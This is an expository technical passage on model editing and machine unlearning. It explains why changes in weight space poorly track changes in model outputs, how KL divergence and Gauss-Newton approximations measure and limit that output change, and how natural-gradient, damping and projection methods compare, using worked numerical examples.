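# Constraining function-space change in model editing and machine unlearning

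## Editing and unlearning as changes to a function

Model editing and machine unlearning alter a neural network after training. Editing changes what the network outputs about chosen facts. Unlearning removes the effect of chosen training data or, in a looser sense, of a chosen body of knowledge. Both are meant to leave the network's other behavior unchanged, and most of the difficulty is in doing so.

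A neural network is a function that calculates an output from an input using a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) writes this function as f(x, θ), where x is the input and θ is all the parameters together. Most parameters are weights, which multiply signals on their way from one layer of the network to the next, and people in the field commonly call all the parameters "weights". Training sets their values, which determine the function the network computes. Different values usually, though not always, give a different function. Function space is the set of all the functions the network could compute under some choice of weights.

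Given some text, a language model outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model receives "So long and thanks for" and returns 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". A program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Answers to questions are generated the same way, so changing an answer means changing some of these probabilities.

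### A new prime minister and a patient's letters

A language model trained in 2019 may still give *Theresa May* a higher probability than *Boris Johnson* after the question "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to explain what a good edit would do. The edited model should name Johnson in response to that question (reliability) and to "Who is the UK PM?", a wording the editor never used (generality). Its output for the unrelated question "What sports team does Messi play for?" should barely change (locality).

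Researchers now score all three as averages over sets of test questions. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) defines reliability as the share of edited questions that get the new answer, and generality as the same share for rephrasings. Locality is the share of unrelated questions on which the edited model agrees with the original model, whether or not the original was correct. If the original model gave the wrong club for Messi, a perfectly local edit to an unrelated fact preserves that wrong answer. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) uses the same three criteria. In its example, the edit makes Claudia Sheinbaum the new president of Mexico, and the rephrased question is "Who currently leads Mexico?"

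For unlearning, suppose a company trained a model on ten million documents, and 200 of them turn out to be one patient's medical letters. Those 200 are the forget set, the examples whose effect the company must remove. The other 9,999,800 are the retain set, the examples on which the model should keep its behaviour. The right output is whatever the model would have produced had it never seen the letters, rather than a new answer that the company supplies. The standard reference point is therefore the retrained model, meaning one trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

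Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for this case. Much of the language-model work called unlearning has a different aim, such as stopping a model from helping with bomb-making. That aim comes from a policy about what the model may output, and someone still has to decide whether the policy covers only step-by-step instructions or also a good deal of ordinary chemistry. Such work is output suppression, which means making unwanted outputs unlikely, whatever training data caused them. Like unlearning, it can damage outputs that nobody meant to change.

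### Why developers change the existing weights

A developer could do both jobs by correcting the data, or deleting the letters, and retraining the model. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, call this the cleanest way to keep a model current but also the slowest and most expensive. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) treats it as computationally intractable for large language models. Retraining also requires the training data. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, point out that the owner of a deployed model often no longer has all of it, and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that outside auditors cannot access proprietary data at all.

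A simple alternative for editing is to leave the network unchanged and put a lookup table in front of it. The table intercepts the question the network gets wrong and returns the right answer. Its reliability and locality are perfect, but as Sinitsin and colleagues observe, it doesn't catch paraphrases of the question.

That leaves changing the weights of the trained network, and in most architectures every prediction depends on all of them. Sinitsin and colleagues measured the effect on a ResNet-18 image classifier that had a test error of 6.3% after training on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. They made 1,000 separate edits. For each one, they took a single test image and adjusted the weights by plain gradient descent until the network gave it a randomly chosen label. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly nudges every weight in the direction that reduces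 the error. On average, relabelling one image changed the error rate over the whole test set by 3.8 percentage points.

More careful editors do much better than that on single edits, but the problem returns as edits accumulate. *KLOD* (2026) reports results for 3,000 sequential edits to the language model Llama3-8B-Instruct on CounterFact, a standard set of test facts. The method it introduces scored 99.70 out of 100 for reliability and 44.75 for locality. That was the highest locality score of any editor compared, and two others scored below 2.

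According to Mitchell and colleagues, fine-tuning a model on a single example tends to overfit even when the new weights are kept close to the old ones as a precaution, which reduces both locality and generality.

### Why distance between weights misleads

A small change to a network's weights can cause a much larger change in its output. Alkhatib and colleagues give the example of a network with two weights, f(x) = a·b·x. If a = 100 and b = 1, the output at x = 1 is 100. Raising b by 0.01 moves the weights a distance of 0.01 but raises that output by 1, to 101. If a were 10,000, the same change in b would raise the output by 100.

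The next move, from (100, 1) to (50, 2), covers a straight-line distance of √(50² + 1²), or about 50.01, roughly 5,000 times as far as the first. The product a·b is still 100, and the output is unchanged at every x.

Real networks also allow weight changes that leave the function the same. Many use units whose response scales in proportion to a positive input, such as the ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes two such changes for these units. The first multiplies a unit's incoming weights and bias (a constant it adds) by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number, as in the move to (50, 2). The second swaps two units in a layer, along with all their connections.

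These rearrangements preserve the output for every possible input. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) calls this the strictest form of symmetry and distinguishes it from forms that hold only for some of the data. The weaker forms are more useful for editing and unlearning because they let outputs change on other inputs, and they turn out to be plentiful. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) constructed sets of directions in which a network's weights can move while its outputs on a given dataset stay nearly constant. In a ReLU network with layers of 64 units, the median distance the weights could move in those directions was about 300 times the distance in generic directions.

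The opposite failure, a small step with a large effect, also occurs in networks of practical size. Alkhatib and colleagues took five pretrained image classifiers and flipped the signs of randomly chosen weights in the first layer, changing the full weight vector by at most 2% of its length. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, ConvNeXt-T lost 81.86 percentage points of accuracy, nearly all it had, after its weights moved by 1.56%. ViT-B/16's weights moved farther, by 1.99%, but it lost only 11.90 points. The experiment doesn't indicate how much damage real edits cause, because they wouldn't flip half the signs in a first layer, as the ConvNeXt-T run did. But it shows that distance alone can't distinguish a ruinous change from a moderate one.

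Depth worsens the problem because each layer passes its error to the next. Alkhatib and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that bounds the relative change in a network's output by a product over its layers. If every weight matrix in a 16-layer network changes by 1%, the compounding alone gives 1.01¹⁶ − 1, or about 17%. Another factor, which also grows exponentially with depth, accounts for how unevenly the layers stretch their inputs. The bound gives only the worst case, so the actual change may be smaller.

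Weight distance still gives some information about how much a function has changed. In *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) tracked distance in both weights and function while a convolutional network learned CIFAR-10. The two distances rose together when measured from the start of training. Between consecutive epochs, however, they were negatively correlated for most of the run, so larger steps in the weights tended to go with smaller changes in the function. Limiting weight movement gives the function some protection, but it's impossible to tell how much without looking at the outputs.

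### Comparing two sets of predictions

Looking at the outputs requires a measure of how far apart two lists of probabilities are. The usual choice for language models is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For an original distribution P and a new one Q over the same possible tokens, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ · ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ).

The KL divergence between the old and new token distributions is the sum, over all tokens, of the logarithm of the old probability divided by the new one, weighted by the old probability. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

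Suppose that only three tokens are possible, and an edit changes their probabilities from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The first token contributes 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.1079, the second contributes 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.3) = −0.0811, and the third contributes nothing because its probability has not changed. The sum is about 0.027 nats. With the new distribution as P, the first two terms are −0.0925 and 0.1216, and the sum is about 0.029 nats.

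The two directions of the KL divergence nearly agree because the change is mild. They differ more when an edit nearly eliminates something the original model sometimes produced. If the probabilities go from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.299, 0.001), the divergence is about 0.38 nats with the original first and about 0.12 with the edited model first. Mitchell and colleagues define locality as a small KL divergence on unrelated inputs, with the original model first, so losing an old output counts as a large violation of locality.

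KL divergence can detect changes that counting matching answers misses. In the (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) case, the most probable token is the same as before the edit, so a locality score based only on the top answer shows no change. The KL divergence is above zero, and a user who samples from the model would eventually notice the difference, since the second token now appears 50% more often.

Averaging this single-input difference over a stated set of inputs gives the function-space distance between two networks. Dhawan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance*, list editing and unlearning among the problems that researchers have framed as limiting this distance or something close to it. They regard KL divergence as the natural measure of difference for classifiers, and a language model in effect classifies each context by its next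 token.

### Weights, activations and outputs

A network's internal activations, which lie between its weights and its output, are the numbers that each layer computes from an input and passes to the next. In f(x) = a·b·x, if the network multiplies by b first, the product b·x is an activation. Changing (a, b) from (100, 1) to (50, 2) doubles this activation, from 1 to 2 at x = 1, but also halves a, so the output stays the same.

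A method that protects the rest of a model's behaviour can therefore hold any of three things fixed, or nearly fixed: the weights, the activations on some set of inputs, or the outputs on some set of inputs. Limiting the weights is the simplest because it requires no data, but it has the defects already described. Holding a layer's activations exactly fixed protects the outputs if the later layers don't change, but it also rules out many harmless changes. Lanzillotta and Hofmann measured this in small networks that classify handwritten digits. In the second and third layers, weight changes that preserve the layer's response to every stored input made up between 0 and 7% of the available dimensions. Changes that preserve the network's final outputs made up 16 to 64%, in a calculation that treats the slope of each unit's response as constant.

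Ikram and colleagues similarly criticize existing editors because their limits on weights or activations relate only indirectly to the capabilities they are meant to protect. A limit on outputs lets weights and activations change as long as the effects cancel by the last layer. However, it applies only to the inputs used to compute it, which are a tiny sample of the text a language model might receive.

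## Measuring how much a model's outputs have changed

Dhawan and colleagues write function-space distance as

D(θ₀, θ₁, p) = E_{x∼p} [ρ(f(x, θ₀), f(x, θ₁))],

where θ₀ and θ₁ are the old and new weights, and ρ measures how far apart two outputs are. The inputs x come from the reference distribution p, and E denotes the average over them. To estimate D, a developer draws N inputs from p, runs both networks on each one and averages the N values of ρ.

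The formula doesn't specify which inputs to use or how to compare the outputs, and averaging is also a choice. Any of these choices can change how an edit is judged.

### Choosing the inputs

Dhawan and colleagues average over the network's training data. Developers of language models often can't do this, so they use a sample of text instead. *Can Generative Retrievers Learn Semantic IDs Without Forgetting How to Speak?* (2026) measures how far language models drift on ordinary text when they learn to output codes for retrievable items. These models gain new tokens for the codes, so the calculation drops those tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Otherwise, any probability on the new tokens would count as damage to the model's language.

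The reference distribution has to leave out inputs whose outputs the edit should change. If it contained many questions about the British prime minister, successfully changing the answer from May to Johnson would produce a large distance, and a limit on D would hinder the edit. For the patient's letters, the natural choice is a sample of the retain set.

In a language model, each x is a context, made up of a prompt and the part of the answer before the next token. Measuring the change therefore requires choosing a source for the partial answers. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, generate them with the old model and average the KL divergence over all token positions, which covers the contexts the old model would have reached.

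### Squared error or KL divergence

For networks that predict quantities, ρ is usually squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the two outputs. Squared error also works on lists of probabilities, but it is insensitive to the loss of a rare output. In the three-token example, going from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) gives 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.020. Going to (0.7, 0.299, 0.001), which nearly eliminates the third token, gives 2 × 0.099², also about 0.020. The KL divergence, with the original model first, is 0.027 for the first change and 0.38 for the second.

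It's less clear whether squared error or KL works better as a training penalty. Dhawan and colleagues tried both on Split CIFAR100, in which a network learns groups of image classes one after another. Switching from squared error to KL raised average accuracy from 76.22% to 78.33% in one version of their method and lowered it from 77.78% to 74.02% in another.

Forward KL, with the original model first, counts the loss of old outputs most heavily. Reverse KL, with the edited model first, rises sharply when the edited model starts producing something the original almost never did. If a token's probability rose from 0.001 to 0.1, the opposite of the change in the example above, forward KL would be only 0.12 and reverse KL would be 0.38. A developer worried that unlearning has introduced gibberish might reasonably check both.

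### What an average hides

Suppose a developer tests an edited model on 1,000 prompts. The KL divergence is 0.001 nats on 990 of them and 3 nats on the other 10. The average is (990 × 0.001 + 10 × 3) / 1,000, or about 0.031. A second edited model with a divergence of 0.031 on every prompt has the same average.

At a divergence of 3 nats, tokens the original model would have picked are typically about 20 times less probable, since e³ ≈ 20. The first model in effect has new answers to ten prompts, while the second has changed slightly everywhere, about as much as in the mild three-token edit.

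The maximum easily distinguishes the two models, at 3 for the first and 0.031 for the second. But nobody can compute a maximum over all the text a model might receive, and the maximum over a sample depends on which prompts it contains. If 1% of prompts produce large changes, a random sample of 100 misses all of them 37% of the time. One compromise is to report the average over the worst 1% of a large sample, which here would be 3 for the first model.

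Rare, large changes also make the ordinary average harder to estimate. Benjamin and colleagues found that a few hundred images were generally enough to estimate a distance to within a few percent, although estimating distances between successive epochs took nearly 1,000. In the example with ten bad prompts, the standard deviation is about 0.30, nearly ten times the average, so reducing the standard error to 5% of the average would take about 37,000 prompts.

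### Penalties and hard limits

A developer can add D to the training loss. If L(θ) is the loss for the edit or the removal, training minimises L(θ) + λD, where λ is the weight on changes to other outputs. Ordinary gradient descent can do this, given a batch of reference inputs and the old model's outputs on them. The developer has to find λ by trying several values.

The alternative is to minimise L(θ) subject to D ≤ ε. A common way to enforce this limit is to keep the same sum but adjust λ during training, raising it when D is above ε and lowering it when D is below. Benjamin and colleagues note that a penalty can also be read as enforcing a constraint. The practical difference is whether the developer fixes the penalty weight λ or the maximum change ε.

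For example, suppose an edit moves a single weight by d, with D = d² and an edit loss of s(1 − d)², where s sets the strength of the edit. With λ = 1, the total loss, s(1 − d)² + λD, is smallest at d = s/(s + 1). An edit with s = 1 therefore gives d = 0.5 and D = 0.25, while one with s = 9 gives d = 0.9 and D = 0.81. A hard limit of 0.25 on D holds both edits to d = 0.5, but it leaves the second with an edit loss of 2.25 instead of 0.09, so that edit may fail.

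So a fixed penalty doesn't guarantee any particular value of D, while a hard limit does, at least on the inputs used to check it. To choose ε sensibly, the developer also needs to know how much performance a given D could cost. Luo and colleagues prove a bound for tasks that score each complete answer:

|change in average score| ≤ B · √(H · D / 2).

B is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and D is the average forward KL per token on the old task, with partial answers from the old model. The proof has three steps:

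- The average score can change by at most B times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that the two models give to any set of answers.
- Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between complete answers.
- The divergence between complete answers is the sum of the divergences at each token, or H · D.

For one-token answers marked right or wrong, D = 0.02 limits the loss of accuracy to 10 percentage points. For 100-token answers, the same D limits the loss to 100 points, which guarantees nothing. A 10-point limit would require D = 0.0002. The bound also applies only to the average score, so a 10-point limit still permits complete failure on a tenth of the prompts.

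### Eight tasks with shuffled pixels

Benjamin and colleagues proposed penalising output change directly to reduce catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new tasks. They knew of no direct precedent. They argued for the penalty partly because weight distance and output distance were only loosely related during training. They also found that three networks with different random starting weights began at roughly the same point in function space and at first followed the same path, even as their weights moved farther apart. The output change per unit of weight movement fell during training and levelled off at about the same time as the test error. A fixed limit on weight movement would therefore allow more output change early in training than late.

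To test the penalty, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on eight versions of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each with the pixels shuffled differently. The network trained on one version at a time, for 10 epochs each. A memory held 1,024 images, divided equally among the earlier versions, along with the network's outputs on each image when it finished training on that image's version. The penalty, with λ = 1.3, applied to any change in those outputs.

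Without protection, the network had almost entirely forgotten the first version by the end. The output penalty preserved accuracy on that version better than retraining on the same 1,024 images every tenth step, which may have caused the network to overfit those images. It also did better than elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises the movement of each weight according to its estimated importance for earlier tasks. But it did worse than synaptic intelligence, another penalty on weights, which estimates importance from each weight's contribution to reducing the loss. Penalising changes in outputs on a small sample of inputs therefore doesn't guarantee a better result than penalising changes in weights.

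### Storing examples or summaries

Storing old images takes memory, but the alternatives can take more. EWC stores a copy of the old weights and an importance value for each one. For the 400-unit network, this adds 1,148,820 numbers, about as many as there are pixels in 1,465 MNIST images. Most summaries of this kind rely on a quadratic approximation to D, which can be inaccurate.

Dhawan and colleagues avoid that approximation by summarizing the inputs with their mean, their covariance, and the fraction of them on which each unit is active. Their method uses this summary to simulate the two networks' outputs. On Split MNIST, in which the network learns the digits in successive groups, a version of this method reached an average accuracy of 99.64%, compared with 63.10% for EWC and 99.54% for the best earlier method with stored examples. Stored examples did slightly better on the harder Split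 CIFAR100, with a top score of 78.33% compared with 77.78% for summaries.

Summaries don't always take less memory than stored examples, because a covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of input dimensions. With 10 classes and 200 stored examples, one version of the summary used 66% less memory than typical example-based methods when inputs had 1,000 dimensions, but 44% more when they had 3,000. Means and covariances would probably also capture little of what matters about text.

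Language models can also generate their own reference inputs. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports a test with a small transformer (2 million parameters) that learned addition, reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. Ordinary training destroyed its accuracy on earlier tasks. Adding examples that the model had generated eliminated the forgetting, and a forward KL penalty on such examples worked slightly better than ordinary next-token training on them. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to include old data. In its model of one old and one new cluster of outputs, training on new data alone reduces the old cluster's share to zero, while mixing in old data makes that share equal to the fraction of old data in the mix. In unlearning, the original model may reproduce some of the letters it should forget, so the developer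 would have to filter the text it generates.

### Does output change predict lost ability?

The best-known evidence comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and is trained to favour those that score well. The researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Each comparison included dozens of runs with different settings. At equal performance on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning lost less performance on unrelated benchmarks.

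Forward KL on the *new* task's inputs, where the outputs are supposed to change, best predicted the loss. Shenfeld and colleagues used these inputs because a general-purpose model has too many earlier tasks to sample. This measure differs from the distance an editor would limit to protect unrelated answers.

They repeated the comparison at a smaller scale so that they could run it many more times. They trained a three-layer network to classify clothing and to label handwritten digits, counting any digit of the right parity as correct. They then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing, with about 500 runs per training method. For each candidate predictor, they fitted a quadratic curve and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

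| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Euclidean (L2) distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Activation change (L2) | 0.55 |
| Unweighted weight change (L1) | 0.34 |

The choice of ρ made a large difference here. Euclidean distance between outputs predicted forgetting no better than weighted parameter change. In the language models, the R² for forward KL was 0.71.

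Heavier training could raise both KL and forgetting without one causing the other. Shenfeld and colleagues partly addressed this by calculating, for each digit image, the fully correct labelling with the smallest KL divergence from the original network's predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence of a causal link in the small network, but they had no explanation for why changing outputs on new inputs should damage old abilities. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the relation between KL and forgetting in its analysis.

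Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a weaker relation in *Retaining by Doing*, where forward KL, estimated on 100 evaluation examples, had a correlation of 0.52 with average losses on other tasks. Reinforcement learning again produced low KL and little forgetting, but between two kinds of supervised training, the one with higher KL sometimes caused less forgetting. When Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on general-knowledge questions, one kind produced a KL of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points, while the other produced a KL of 9.2 and a loss of 11.9 points. Pooling the tasks may have weakened the overall correlation, since supervised training produced KL values of about 800 to 1,250 on an arithmetic task and at most 61 on the other two.

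Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, studied a task closer to editing, in which models learn new facts from documents. They measured KL on the training documents and compared it with declines in instruction-following and mathematics. Across two models and two sets of documents, the eight correlations ranged from −0.55 to +0.54, and three were negative. Each correlation was calculated from only six fine-tuned models, so a moderate relation is still possible, but these results give little reason to rely on one.

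Padmanabhan and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty, with mixed results. After training on synthetic news, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct scored 23.87 in mathematics without the penalty and 36.18 with it, close to its original 37.24. The 7-billion-parameter version fell from 49.85 to 24.47 without the penalty and to 27.57 with it. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct followed instructions slightly worse with the penalty than without it.

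Luo and colleagues attribute such failures to measuring KL on the wrong inputs. They trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five tasks in sequence by reinforcement learning. A KL penalty on the current task raised final average accuracy from 48.46% to 52.15%, but gave no consistent gain across model sizes. Their method uses weight movement to approximate a limit on KL for *earlier* tasks. It reached 67.32%, compared with 55.93% for the best competing reinforcement-learning method, and produced much lower KL on the earlier tasks than that method did. The result supports their explanation but doesn't isolate KL as the cause, because their method works by restricting selected weights.

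A large KL need not mean a large loss of performance, even when it is measured on the right inputs. A model that starts answering "It's Paris" instead of "Paris" has changed its next-token probabilities considerably, but its answer is still correct. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, measured KL on the benchmarks they used to test retained abilities. Their reinforcement-learning model had a larger KL from the original than their supervised model, yet it retained more. They tested a single 3-billion-parameter model, and the reinforcement learning started from the supervised version, so the two runs weren't independent. Still, the result is compatible with the bound of Luo and colleagues, which limits how much performance can drop when KL is small but doesn't require any drop when KL is large.

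## Turning a limit on outputs into a limit on weights

A developer can compute D for a chosen weight change by running the old and new networks on reference inputs, but this doesn't identify which change to choose. For small changes, a formula gives D directly from the weights, and the developer can use it to derive the best change under a given limit.

Write δ for the weight change θ₁ − θ₀. When δ is small,

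D(θ₀, θ₀ + δ, p) ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, where G = E[JᵀHJ].

The Gauss-Newton matrix G has a row and a column for every weight. To compute δᵀGδ, we multiply together the two changes and the entry of G for each pair of weights, then add the results over all pairs.

### Deriving the formula

For a single input x, the Jacobian J has one row per output and one column per weight, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes as that weight changes. A small weight change δ therefore moves the outputs by about u = Jδ.

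In a language model, the outputs in this calculation are the logits, the raw scores that the model exponentiates and rescales to get probabilities. KL divergence is zero at u = 0 and is never negative, so u = 0 is a minimum and the slope there is zero in every direction. The first-order term of the expansion is the slope times u, so it vanishes, which leaves ½uᵀHu as the leading term.

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence with respect to the logits, so it measures how sharply the divergence curves upward as the logits change. If the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, the diagonal entries of H are pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and the off-diagonal entries are −pᵢpⱼ. A small change to one logit therefore increases the divergence most when that token's probability is near one half. Raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change the divergence because the probabilities stay the same.

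Substituting Jδ for u gives ½δᵀJᵀHJδ for one input. The weight change δ is the same for every input, so averaging over the reference distribution gives ½δᵀGδ, where G = E[JᵀHJ]. For a regression network with half the squared error as ρ, H is the identity matrix and G is E[JᵀJ].

In the earlier example, an edit changed three token probabilities from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The quadratic formula gives a KL divergence of 0.024 nats for that change, and the exact value is 0.027.

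*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) points out that forward and reverse KL have the same second-order term, so a limit based on G can't distinguish losing an old output from gaining a new one. For KL, G also equals the Fisher information matrix. It can be estimated by drawing a token from the model's own predictions, computing the gradient of that token's log-probability, multiplying the gradient by its transpose, and averaging over many inputs.

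The token has to be sampled from the model. Many programs instead use the actual next token in the text, which gives the "empirical Fisher". *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) concludes that this substitute is not guaranteed to capture useful second-order information. In the extreme case where a regression model fits every reference target perfectly, all its gradients on those targets are zero. Its empirical Fisher is then zero too, so a penalty based on it would not penalize any weight change.

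### Models that stopped training early

Ikram and colleagues start from the loss on a set of reference examples with known answers, and an edit should keep this loss about the same. The loss's expansion has a first-order term unless training has brought the loss to a minimum. Developers usually stop training a language model before that point, and the reference text may differ from the training data anyway.

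Limiting the change in loss can also permit large changes in output. Suppose a network's output equals its only weight w, which is currently 1, and the correct output is 3. If the loss is half the squared error, it is (1 − 3)²/2 = 2. Changing w to 5 leaves the loss at 2 but changes the output by 4.

A Bregman divergence avoids both problems. It measures the gap between a convex function and the tangent to that function at a starting point. For a loss ℓ, old outputs z₀ and new outputs z, it is

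B(z, z₀) = ℓ(z) − ℓ(z₀) − ∇ℓ(z₀)·(z − z₀).

In the one-weight example, the slope at the old output is −2, so B = 2 − 2 + 2·4 = 8, which is half the squared change in output.

B is never negative, because a convex function never falls below its tangent, and it is zero at the old outputs. Its first-order term is therefore zero there, even if training stopped early. Ikram and colleagues prove that its second-order term is exactly ½δᵀGδ. The ordinary loss has another second-order term, the product of the network's curvature and the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs. B has ∇ℓ(z) − ∇ℓ(z₀) in place of that slope, and this difference is zero at the old outputs, so the extra term vanishes.

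Language models train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they give the correct token. For this loss, the correct token cancels out of B, leaving exactly the forward KL divergence, which takes the original model as its first argument. A developer who limits forward KL is therefore already limiting this Bregman divergence.

### The largest gain for a fixed output change

Let g be the gradient of the quantity that the edit should increase, such as the log-probability of *Boris Johnson* as the answer to the question about the prime minister. A small δ increases that quantity by about gᵀδ. The developer wants the δ that maximizes gᵀδ subject to ½δᵀGδ ≤ ε.

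At the best δ, moving slightly along the boundary of the limit can't increase the gain. The gradient of the gain, g, must therefore point in the same direction as the gradient of the limit, Gδ. Solving for δ makes it proportional to G⁻¹g, and setting the output change equal to ε fixes its length:

δ = √(2ε / gᵀG⁻¹g) · G⁻¹g.

The natural gradient, G⁻¹g, gives the largest gain per unit of change in the outputs, rather than per unit of distance in the weights as the ordinary gradient does. Replacing the hard limit with a penalty λD gives δ = G⁻¹g/λ, which has the same direction.

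The same solution applies to unlearning if g points towards a higher loss on the forget set. The K-FADE method in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) takes such steps.

### An example with two weights

Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. On the retained inputs, x₁² averages 1, x₂² averages 0.01, and x₁x₂ averages 0. J is (x₁, x₂), and G is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.01. The mean squared change in the retained outputs is δᵀGδ = δ₁² + 0.01δ₂².

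An edit must raise the output at the input (1, 1) by 1, so δ₁ + δ₂ has to equal 1. The table compares four ways of doing this.

| Method | Weight change | Distance moved | Mean squared change on retained inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weight change | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.707 | 0.2525 |
| Natural gradient | (1, 100)/101 | 0.990 | 0.0099 |
| Natural gradient with damping of 0.1 | (1, 10)/11 | 0.914 | 0.0165 |
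| Projection onto the second weight | (0, 1) | 1.000 | 0.0100 |

The gradient g is (1, 1), so G⁻¹g is (1, 100), and dividing this by 101 gives a weight change that raises the output by exactly 1. This change moves the weights 40% farther than the smallest change that gives the same rise, but it disturbs the retained outputs about 25 times less. The disturbance is smaller because x₂ is usually close to zero on the retained inputs, so even a large change in w₂ has little effect on their outputs.

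### Damping

If x₂ were always zero on the retained inputs, the second diagonal entry of G would be zero and G would have no inverse. The developer could increase w₂ by any amount without changing any retained output. Large networks have many such flat or nearly flat directions, where small errors in estimating G produce very large steps.

The usual remedy is damping, which replaces G⁻¹g with (G + μI)⁻¹g for some small positive μ. This is equivalent to adding ½μ‖δ‖² to the penalty, so damping reintroduces a mild penalty on weight distance. In the two-weight example, setting μ = 0.1 shifts the ratio of the two weight changes from 1:100 to 1:10. As μ grows, the solution approaches (0.5, 0.5).

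*Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) calls damping "non-optional" for essentially any method of this type. Damping also guards against trusting the quadratic formula too far from the starting weights. A common rule, explained in *Revisiting Natural Gradient for Deep Networks* (2013), is to raise the damping when the formula predicts the effect of a step badly and lower it when the prediction is good.

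The damped step also appears in influence functions, which estimate how deleting a training example would change a model. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compared these estimates with the changes in two models. One was retrained from scratch without the example. The other was the original model after further training to raise its loss on the example, with a Bregman penalty on output changes and a penalty on weight distance. For five networks trained on handwritten digits, the estimated changes in test loss had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with those of the penalised model, but only −0.55 to 0.45 with those of the retrained model. A damped Gauss-Newton step can therefore solve the output-limited problem well but predict the effect of retraining poorly.

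### Projection onto flat directions

A developer can also remove the parts of g that lie in directions where G is large and follow what remains, instead of multiplying g by G⁻¹. CrispEdit, an editor by Ikram and colleagues, does this by discarding the directions of highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total. In the two-weight example, the first direction accounts for just over 99% of the total curvature, so a 99% threshold removes it and the edit changes only the second weight.

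Here, projection does almost as well as the natural gradient. But suppose the output has to rise by 1 at the input (1, 0.01) instead. Projection keeps w₁ fixed, so w₂ must increase by 100, and the mean squared change on the retained inputs is 0.01 × 100² = 100. The natural gradient changes both weights by 1/1.01, for a mean squared change of 0.99. When an edit needs a direction that the retained outputs also depend on, the natural gradient penalizes movement along it but still allows some, whereas projection allows none.

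Projection also treats every direction it keeps the same, while the natural gradient favours the flattest. One advantage of projection is that the length of a step doesn't matter if the remaining directions are exactly flat, at least while the quadratic formula holds. A developer can also compute the projection once and then train on the edit with ordinary gradient steps.

### A matrix too large to store

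For a model with 8 billion weights, G has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would take about 256 million terabytes to store at four bytes each.

Some methods approximate G⁻¹g without forming the matrix G. They use an iterative solver that repeatedly multiplies G by vectors, and each product takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step on the same data. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues note in *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) that these solvers often need thousands of steps. Using a small batch of reference inputs reduces the compute per step, but McKinney and colleagues point out that the method then protects only the outputs on that batch.

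The alternative is to store a simplified G. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs (16 million weights), the main options compare as follows.

| Version of G for the layer | Numbers stored |
|---|---|
| Exact | 256 trillion |
| Diagonal | 16 million |
| K-FAC | 32 million |
| Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) | 48 million |

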